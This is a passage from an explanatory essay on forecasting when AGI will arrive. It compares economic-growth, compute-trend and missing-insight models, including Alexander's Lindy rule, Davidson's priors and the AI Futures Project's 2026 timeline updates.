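- Effort in chip research rises by f percent. The return to research on chips is about 5, so chips eventually become 5f percent better, and the same money runs 5f percent more AI.
- Effort in AI software research also rises by f percent. With a return of about 1, each chip can do f percent more AI work.
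- The rest of the economy produces about 1.5f percent more if labour earns 60% of income, because AI does more of the work and technology in general improves. The extra output pays for more chips.

The total is 7.5f percent. It exceeds the original 1% when f is above 1/7.5, or about 13%.

Davidson and colleagues report the same threshold, 13%, for an economy that automates all sectors equally. In a column on their results, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they add that automating 8% of tasks would be enough to double the economy's steady growth. They find that a task in chip research matters about ten times as much as one in the production of ordinary goods, or five times as much in the simplified version. If chips reached physical limits and stopped improving, the threshold in the simplified version would rise from 13% to about 40%.

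The returns used here also come from decades in which research effort grew gradually. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions whether they can predict an explosion, since many artificial researchers added suddenly might not be able to divide the work as well.

A more basic problem with the 13% figure is that the model behind it leaves out bottlenecks. In the model, a given percentage increase in AI labour always raises output by the same percentage, however scarce human labour becomes in comparison. Under that assumption, a restaurant with three cooks could serve any number of dinners if it bought enough dishwashers. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and cite work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which bottlenecks make AI-driven growth tail off.

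Benjamin Jones gives the example of a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine in 2018. Farming has fallen from about half of the American economy to a couple of percent, because food became cheap and people spent their money on things that were still hard to provide. Computers have likewise automated more and more tasks for decades without making the economy grow faster.

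Davidson and colleagues respond that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. But this makes the argument partly circular again, because AI can take over new tasks only if it becomes more capable or more people learn to use it. If the remaining tasks are the ones that need the missing insights, growth will stall just when it was supposed to help.

Their fastest scenario has a similar difficulty. It reaches infinite output within six years if AI does all AI software research and 5% of the work everywhere else. An AI that could do all of that research could look for the missing insights itself, without waiting for the economy to grow. In a case just above the threshold, the explosion could take many decades. Partial automation could therefore make the world somewhat richer before AGI arrives and help pay for larger training runs, but it is much less likely to make the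 world 10^14 times richer first.

### Growth without new ideas

Another problem with relying on growth instead of insight is that, in these models, growth can't continue without new ideas. Without better technology, each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, and output per person eventually stops rising. A world with no new ideas at all would therefore never become rich enough to reach AGI by brute force.

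So the claim must mean that people have no new ideas about AI but keep having them about everything else, such as power stations, mining, medicine and chips. This is coherent, because a government might ban AI research but allow people to build computers, or the missing insights might be much harder to find than any others.

The economy would have to double 46 times to grow by a factor of 10^14, and with a population of about ten billion, nearly all of those doublings would have to come from new ideas. It would be strange for researchers to make that many discoveries in other fields yet fail to find the half-dozen that Carmack thought AI needed. A world that rich could also employ far more AI researchers and run far larger experiments than today's. Unless something prevented them from looking, researchers would probably find the insights long before the economy was large enough to do without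 them.

### Spending on AI computing

Spending on AI can grow much faster than the economy because it starts as a small share of the total. According to a column by Davidson and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate it would grow by a factor of 10^14 in 27 years.

AI computing can't keep doubling every seven months for long. That pace amounts to 3.3-fold growth a year. Benjamin Jones puts the improvement in computing per dollar at a little over 30% a year, so most of the increase must come from spending, which has to grow about 2.5-fold a year. If AI computing now takes 0.5% of world output, at that rate it would take 5% in two and a half years and all of it in less than six.

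Once the share of the economy spent on computing stops rising, computing can grow only as fast as the economy and improvements in chips allow. If the economy grows 3% a year and chips improve 30% a year, computing doubles about every two years and four months, four times more slowly than now. Improvements in chips are also limited. Even if chips became a million times cheaper to run, roughly the most that physics seems to allow without reversible computing, and the world spent 1% of its yearly output, about a trillion dollars, on a single run, rerunning evolution would still need an economy 100,000 times larger than today's. Reaching that size would take 384 years at 3% growth.

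Economic growth matters much less for scaling up known methods. A training run of 3 × 10^31 FLOP, about a million times GPT-4's, would cost $30 trillion today. If computing per dollar kept improving by 30% a year, the same run would cost $30 billion in 26 years, even with no economic growth.

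## What the number of missing insights does to a forecast date

If economic growth can't replace the missing insights, the date of AGI depends on how long people take to find them. A forecaster then has to convert the number of insights into years.

### Insights that arrive at random

The simplest model treats insights as random events that occur at an average rate of r a year. If n missing insights must be found one after another, finding them all takes n/r years on average, with a standard deviation of √n/r. For Carmack's half-dozen, at a rate of one every five years, the average is 30 years, with a standard deviation of 12 years. The search has a one-in-ten chance of taking less than 16 years and the same chance of taking more than 46. The chance of finding all six within ten years is under 2%.

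The average wait doesn't depend on how finely the ideas are divided. If each insight is a hundred small ones, 600 are missing and they arrive at 20 a year, so the average is still 30 years. But the standard deviation falls to just over one year, because lucky and unlucky waits cancel out. People who think progress comes in a few large steps should therefore be much less sure of their dates than people who think it comes in many small ones.

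Most people are also unsure of n. In April, Hassabis gave even odds that nothing is missing, and otherwise expected one or two big ideas. That might mean a 50% chance of none, 25% of one and 25% of two. At one insight every five years, the average delay would then be just under four years, with an even chance of no delay and a 14% chance of a delay longer than ten years.

The rate may also change. If it grows by a fraction g a year, the expected number of insights found reaches n after

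t = (1/g) · ln(1 + g·n/r)

If g is 0.1, six insights take about 14 years instead of 30. The same formula works when the rate is shrinking, in which case g is negative.

| Missing insights | Years at a steady rate | Years if the rate grows 10% a year | Years if the rate falls 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| 6 | 30 | 14 | never |
| 20 | 100 | 24 | never |

The number of missing insights matters much less when the rate of discovery is growing. Twenty insights at a growing rate take less time than six at a steady one, so a disagreement about the growth rate, g, can easily change the forecast date more than a disagreement about the number of insights, n. If the rate instead falls by 5% a year, the field can expect to find only four more insights in total, and it has about a 21% chance of ever finding six.

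The rate can grow only if the number of researchers, human or artificial, rises faster than the problems get harder. The formula also leaves out the time needed to test each idea, which extra researchers may not be able to shorten.

### Alexander's waiting rule

Nobody knows r, but Alexander's method doesn't need it. His Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms applies Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last advance of a given size came a years ago, the next has a 50% chance of coming within a years and a 25% chance of coming within a/3 years.

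The reasoning behind these numbers is that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two advances. Half of the time, today is in the second half of the gap, so less time remains than has passed. A quarter of the time, it is in the last quarter, so the remaining wait is less than a third of the time that has passed. In general,

chance of waiting longer than t = a / (a + t)

The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so he expects an advance of that size within nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. He expects an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, within 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within about five. He concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still give a 25% chance that somebody will develop it in the next three to five years, which is about as soon as people who trust language models expect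 AGI.

But the same rule gives a 25% chance that the next advance comparable to the transformer takes more than 27 years, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81. Very long waits are likely enough to make the average wait infinite. The median date also moves later as time passes without an advance, from 2035 when estimated in 2026 to 2043 when estimated in 2030.

If AGI needs two such advances in a row, and the waits are independent with a median of nine years each, the median time to find both is 28 years, more than three times as long as for one. The chance of finding both within five years is 8%, compared with 36% for one.

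Treating the waits between advances as independent may be too pessimistic. If the next advance comes quickly, that suggests such advances are fairly common, so the one after it will probably come quickly too. If a single unknown rate governs all the waits, the chance of finding n advances within t years is (t/(a + t))^n, and the median wait for two advances falls to 22 years. The median for six is 73 years if each is as large as the transformer, although Carmack may have had smaller advances in mind.

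The forecast depends heavily on which past advance the rule counts from, so the date mostly reflects an opinion about the size of the missing insight. Alexander's list also includes the reasoning models of 2024. If AGI needs only one more advance of that size, the median wait is two years, with a one-in-four chance that it comes within eight months. If AGI needs something as fundamental as neural networks, which date from the 1950s, the median wait is about 70 years.

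It also gives the date of the next large advance, which may not be the right one. If only half of transformer-sized advances would supply the insight AGI needs, the median wait doubles to 18 years.

Alexander expects new paradigms to come sooner than the rule implies because the field keeps gaining researchers, and he calls the rule a useful upper bound. He also answers the objection that a new idea takes time to become useful. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of those years scaling up, and the chips they bought would be available for the next idea. This is a good reply if the next idea runs well on those chips, but backpropagation, which Werbos described in 1974, lacked enough data and suitable hardware until about 2010.

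Alexander's own list provides a rough test of the rule. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given even odds of another landmark by 1985. The next one on his list came in 2010. The rule would have given a 21% chance of a wait of 34 years or more, so the delay does not refute it.

### Using the whole history of the field

In the Median Group's 2018 model, the user guesses what fraction of the necessary insights people have already found, instead of a count, and the model calculates when they will find the rest at the historical pace. A later version explicitly states its main assumption, that AI advances by accumulating insights and that spending more on computing is not enough.

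According to Epoch AI, the model counts discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM and fits a straight line to their number since 1945. The forecast date depends heavily on the share of needed insights already found. In a simplified version that treats 1945 as the start of the search, researchers had been searching for 73 years by 2018. If they had found three-quarters of the insights by then, the rest would take another 24 years, until 2042. If they had found half, the rest would take until 2091, and if they had found a tenth, until 2675.

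Using a share avoids having to decide what counts as one insight, because someone who counts more past insights also sees a faster pace. But nobody can measure the share.

Users who don't want to guess the total number of insights can choose a Pareto distribution, which leaves a substantial chance that the total is enormous. Epoch AI's review gives a median date after the year 3000 for this model. In the simplified version, a date that late implies that the field has probably found less than 7% of the insights it needs. This is a very pessimistic starting assumption, and a list of past insights can't confirm or refute it.

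The straight line is also doubtful. Epoch AI notes that it is too optimistic if researchers have already found the easy insights, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) needs neither a count nor a share. Davidson treats AI research as a series of trials, all of which have failed so far, and asks how likely the next one is to succeed. He starts from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In a slightly more general form, if the first trial had a chance of 1/N, the chance of success after k failures is

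1 / (N + k)

Laplace's own rule sets N to 2, which assumes a 50% chance of success in the first trial. If each calendar year since AI research began as a field in 1956 is one trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The chance of success in the next year was then 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 was about 20%. Davidson considers a 50% chance in the first year far too high. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance by 2036 falls to 4%.

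The forecast date also depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial is a year of one researcher's work rather than a calendar year, a growing field gets through trials faster, so success comes sooner. Davidson tried several definitions, starting dates and first-trial chances, then combined them.

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of no success in the m years after 2020 is 65/(65 + m). This is Alexander's formula with a equal to 65 instead of nine, and it puts the median in 2085 instead of 2035. Most of the 50-year difference comes from counting from when the field began rather than from when the transformer appeared.

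Epoch AI compared both models with Cotra's compute-based forecast. Its staff also weighted five models by how likely they judged each model's assumptions to be essentially right. Epoch AI estimated some of the percentages by fitting a curve.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Group | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 3% |
| Davidson's priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 28% |
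| Cotra's computing estimates | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 50% |

Davidson's priors leave out everything people have learned about how close AI is to the goal. A year in which AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis would count as one more failure to build AGI, the same as a year with no progress. Davidson left this evidence out deliberately, because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust, but the forecast now depends almost entirely on that adjustment.

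### Forecasts that don't count insights

Most current forecasters treat new insights as part of a smooth rate of algorithmic progress rather than counting them. They then estimate when effective compute will reach the level AGI needs. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, built the best-known model of this kind and described it in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

The December 2025 version has three stages.

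1. It extrapolates METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, with length measured by the time a person needs. This gives the effective compute required for an "automated coder", which could replace all of a company's programmers.
2. AI then improves in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it reaches the level of the best human researcher. At that point it is a "superhuman AI researcher" and the company no longer needs human researchers.
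3. AI improves itself until it exceeds the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then far exceeds them.

In the model, the speed of software improvement depends on programmers, chips for experiments and research taste, and improvement gets harder as ideas run out. The model doesn't represent individual insights.

The forecast extrapolates a trend that includes the reasoning models of 2024 and many smaller ideas, so it in effect assumes that ideas of similar value will keep arriving on time. This is a good approximation if many small ideas drive progress, because random variations cancel out, but it works less well if progress depends on a few large insights. Kokotajlo considered giving new paradigms a percentage chance each year of changing the slope of the trend, but left the question open.

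Forecasts based on computing power have a fairly good record. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg (later a co-founder of DeepMind) each predicted AGI in the late 2020s from estimates of how much computing the brain does. Neither needed to foresee the transformer. But Hans Moravec used the same kind of estimate in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

The AI Futures Project also uses Lindy's Law, but in the opposite way to Alexander. The group reasons that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted, so they are willing to extend METR's trend for a few years but wouldn't confidently extend it for thirty. So the age of the current approach can support either a forecast that it will soon reach AGI or a forecast that something will soon replace it.

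The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, added another way to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. It uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If the last few coding tasks required a new idea, uplift might stall at 8 or 10, and the earlier data might contain no sign of this.

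### How far the dates have moved

The forecasters' own medians have moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians up to January 2026, and the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* adds the change they made in April. The table uses their current definition of AGI, which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher bar than matching a skilled human.

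| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They estimate that AI itself is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

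They checked this with several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match November's speed-up, and a later date if the simulations must also match their estimate for May.

Others made similar but smaller changes. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if there is no slowdown. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

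These forecasters attribute their changes mostly to benchmark results, measured speed-ups and corrections to their own models. None of them revised a count of missing insights. Their dates therefore depend on the assumption that the measured trend leads all the way to AGI.

### Adding a missing insight to a current forecast

To see what happens if that assumption is wrong, suppose known methods would produce AGI at the end of 2027 if they are enough. If they aren't, AGI needs one more advance as large as the transformer and arrives as soon as somebody makes it, but not before the end of 2027. Alexander's rule, applied from December 2026, gives the wait for that advance.

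| Chance that an insight is missing | Median date of AGI | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | end of 2027 | 0% |
| 30% | end of 2027 | 12% |
| 60% | late 2028 | 23% |
| 90% | early 2034 | 35% |
| 100% | end of 2035 | 39% |

Raising the chance of a missing insight from zero to 30% doesn't change the median date, but it adds a long tail of later dates. A median is therefore a poor way to report a belief about missing insights, because two people can both say "2027" even if one of them thinks there is a substantial chance of waiting until the 2040s.

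The calculation also assumes that people keep searching for insights at the historical pace. Automated AI research could speed up the search, depending on when it arrives. Kokotajlo thinks continual learning and learning from less data are the most plausible gaps in current methods, and in December 2025 he wouldn't have been surprised if AI had come only a small fraction of the way to human level in either. But he doubted that automating AI research requires closing these gaps, because a company could pool what all its deployed agents learn, retrain its models regularly, and let them keep very large collections of notes. He thought the remaining paradigm shifts would soon follow once AI sped up research dramatically.

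On this view, the number of missing insights matters less than whether any of them must come before automation. Suppose two are missing, the search for them begins at the start of 2027, each takes human researchers ten years, and automated researchers work ten times as fast. If research is automated at the start of 2028 without either insight, both will be found by the end of 2029. If automation needs one of them, people will find it at the start of 2037 and automated researchers will find the other by the start of 2038, eight years later than in the first case.

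The tenfold speed-up could be too high if experiments take a fixed time. In the August update, Halstead allows for "unknown serial bottlenecks", steps that a mathematical model leaves out. He gives them a 25% chance of lengthening the time from automated coder to AGI to at least six months. The group had only recently noticed one such step, the time needed to retrain a model before it can benefit from a new algorithm. A missing insight that takes years to find would be a far larger bottleneck than those Halstead allows for.

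Halstead also lowers the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. These changes cover everything the model may leave out, including slower progress on alignment. Even if missing insights accounted for all of the remaining 20%, that would be a modest allowance compared with the view that at least one is certainly missing.

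### If computing grows more slowly after 2030

Many forecasters expect the yearly chance of AGI to be unusually high until about 2030 and then to fall. Once spending on AI can rise only as fast as the economy, training compute will grow more slowly, and so will the number of experiments researchers can run.

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute has a 10% chance of producing AGI. The world's AI computing now grows about 3.3-fold a year, roughly half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the yearly chance is about 5%. If growth slows to a doubling every 28 months, the yearly chance falls to 1.3%, and the chance of AGI within a decade falls from about 40% to 12%.

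In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected slower growth in training compute and the human workforce to slow progress, before accounting for AI's own contribution. This expected slowdown partly explains the long tails of their distributions. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His probability therefore rises by 40 percentage points in the five years before the median, but takes more than fifty years to rise by another 40.

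The slowdown has not arrived yet. In March 2025, Todd argued that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, training by trial and error, letting models think for longer, and building better software around them. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that all four were still working in October 2026 and that AI had improved faster than he predicted.

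If AGI arrives before 2030, the slowdown won't matter. If it doesn't, the argument implies that people should expect a long wait, even though AI will be more capable than it is today. The argument is stronger for people who think AGI mainly needs more compute than for those who think it needs an insight, because companies have more reason to try new ideas when extra chips stop producing better models. But an insight that shows its value only in very large experiments would take longer to find.

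### Two reasons to distrust the trend

Byrnes and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, doubt that anyone can use trends in language models to predict when AGI will arrive, but their reasons have different consequences.

Byrnes expects one very large discovery, followed by a short path to superintelligence that needs very little computing. If he is right, METR's measurements show how fast companies are approaching the limits of the wrong method, and slower growth in computing would hardly matter. The date would depend almost entirely on when that discovery comes, which is very uncertain because the idea could already be in an obscure paper or could take decades. OpenAI released the first GPT model in June 2018, and eight years later its successors were proving results that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. So the lack of an impressive rival paradigm today is weak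 evidence that none will reach AGI by the mid-2030s.

Benson-Tilsen thinks many ideas are missing. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with fellow AI safety researcher Abram Demski, he argues that evolution found the many algorithmic ideas behind human intelligence through a very long and rich search, and that people have found only a few of them. A child works out largely for herself what a chair is and then learns the word for it, whereas a language model copies the concept from people. Benson-Tilsen asks why the fact that AI keeps learning new tasks should mean it will soon be able to do truly novel ones.

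Demski, who gave roughly even odds that AI would be rapidly improving itself by 2029, replied that companies had already changed their methods twice when the old ones reached a limit. Training on human feedback let models go beyond imitating ordinary text, and training on problems with checkable answers let them go beyond human judgement. He also cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which transformers trained on about as much language as a child encounters performed roughly as well as GPT-2.

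They also discussed the objection that fixing one flaw at a time only reveals another. Demski answered that researchers who fail to improve an AI can try again. They only need to fix enough flaws themselves for AI to take over the work.

Some of Benson-Tilsen's evidence is now out of date. In 2025 he and Demski agreed that language models did poorly at novel tasks, and Demski complained that the models' proofs of new theorems usually assumed what they were supposed to prove. The mathematics of 2026 shows that this weakness was temporary. The other part of Benson-Tilsen's case, that models need far more data than people do, has held up better.

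Benson-Tilsen gives no count, so his view doesn't imply a particular date. Twenty missing insights at one every five years would take a century, give or take 22 years. If the rate grew by 10% a year, they would take 24 years. He concludes only that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years. Someone who thinks many ideas are missing can still expect AGI in the 2040s if AI speeds up the search.

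Demski's forecasts show how little the available evidence constrains predictions. He says his median forecast for AGI has been decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after conversations with Kokotajlo.

### A gradual or sudden arrival

The number of missing insights also affects how much warning people would get. Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, contrasts a world where known methods are enough with one where a single crucial idea is missing.

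If known methods are enough, each generation of models would get a little better at long tasks. AI would rise from the level of an intern to a junior programmer, then a senior one, and eventually a leading researcher. This might take only weeks or months inside one company, but there would be no sudden jump. It would also require an enormous industrial effort, which governments could monitor and restrict.

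If one idea is missing, AI might remain a set of increasingly useful tools until somebody finds it. Tyre thinks the world could then go from narrow tools to an uncontrolled superintelligence within hours or days, because the first system to use the idea would keep the abilities in which today's models already beat people. Governments would find this much harder to prevent, because it would depend on one researcher's idea rather than a visible industrial project.

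The jump would probably be larger if the idea came late. Each year of waiting adds to the abilities the first AGI would inherit and to the chips it could run on. Kokotajlo suspects something similar about AGI that arrives after a long delay. He adds that the first method to work would probably waste a lot of computing power, leaving plenty of room for quick improvements.

Recent insights have arrived more gradually than this. OpenAI had a prototype of its reasoning method by November 2023, about ten months before it released a reasoning model, and improved the method over several generations. One reply to Tyre put the chance of the extreme case, a month-long breakthrough that turns fairly weak AI into very powerful AI, at about 10%. It gave about 40% to a milder version, in which a new method from the previous year briefly makes progress much faster.

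In Tyre's gradual world, forecasters can narrow their dates as AGI gets closer. In his sudden world, benchmarks may look much the same a month before the discovery as they did a year earlier. If insights arrive at random at a steady rate of one every five years, then even on the day before someone finds the last one, the expected wait for it is still five years.
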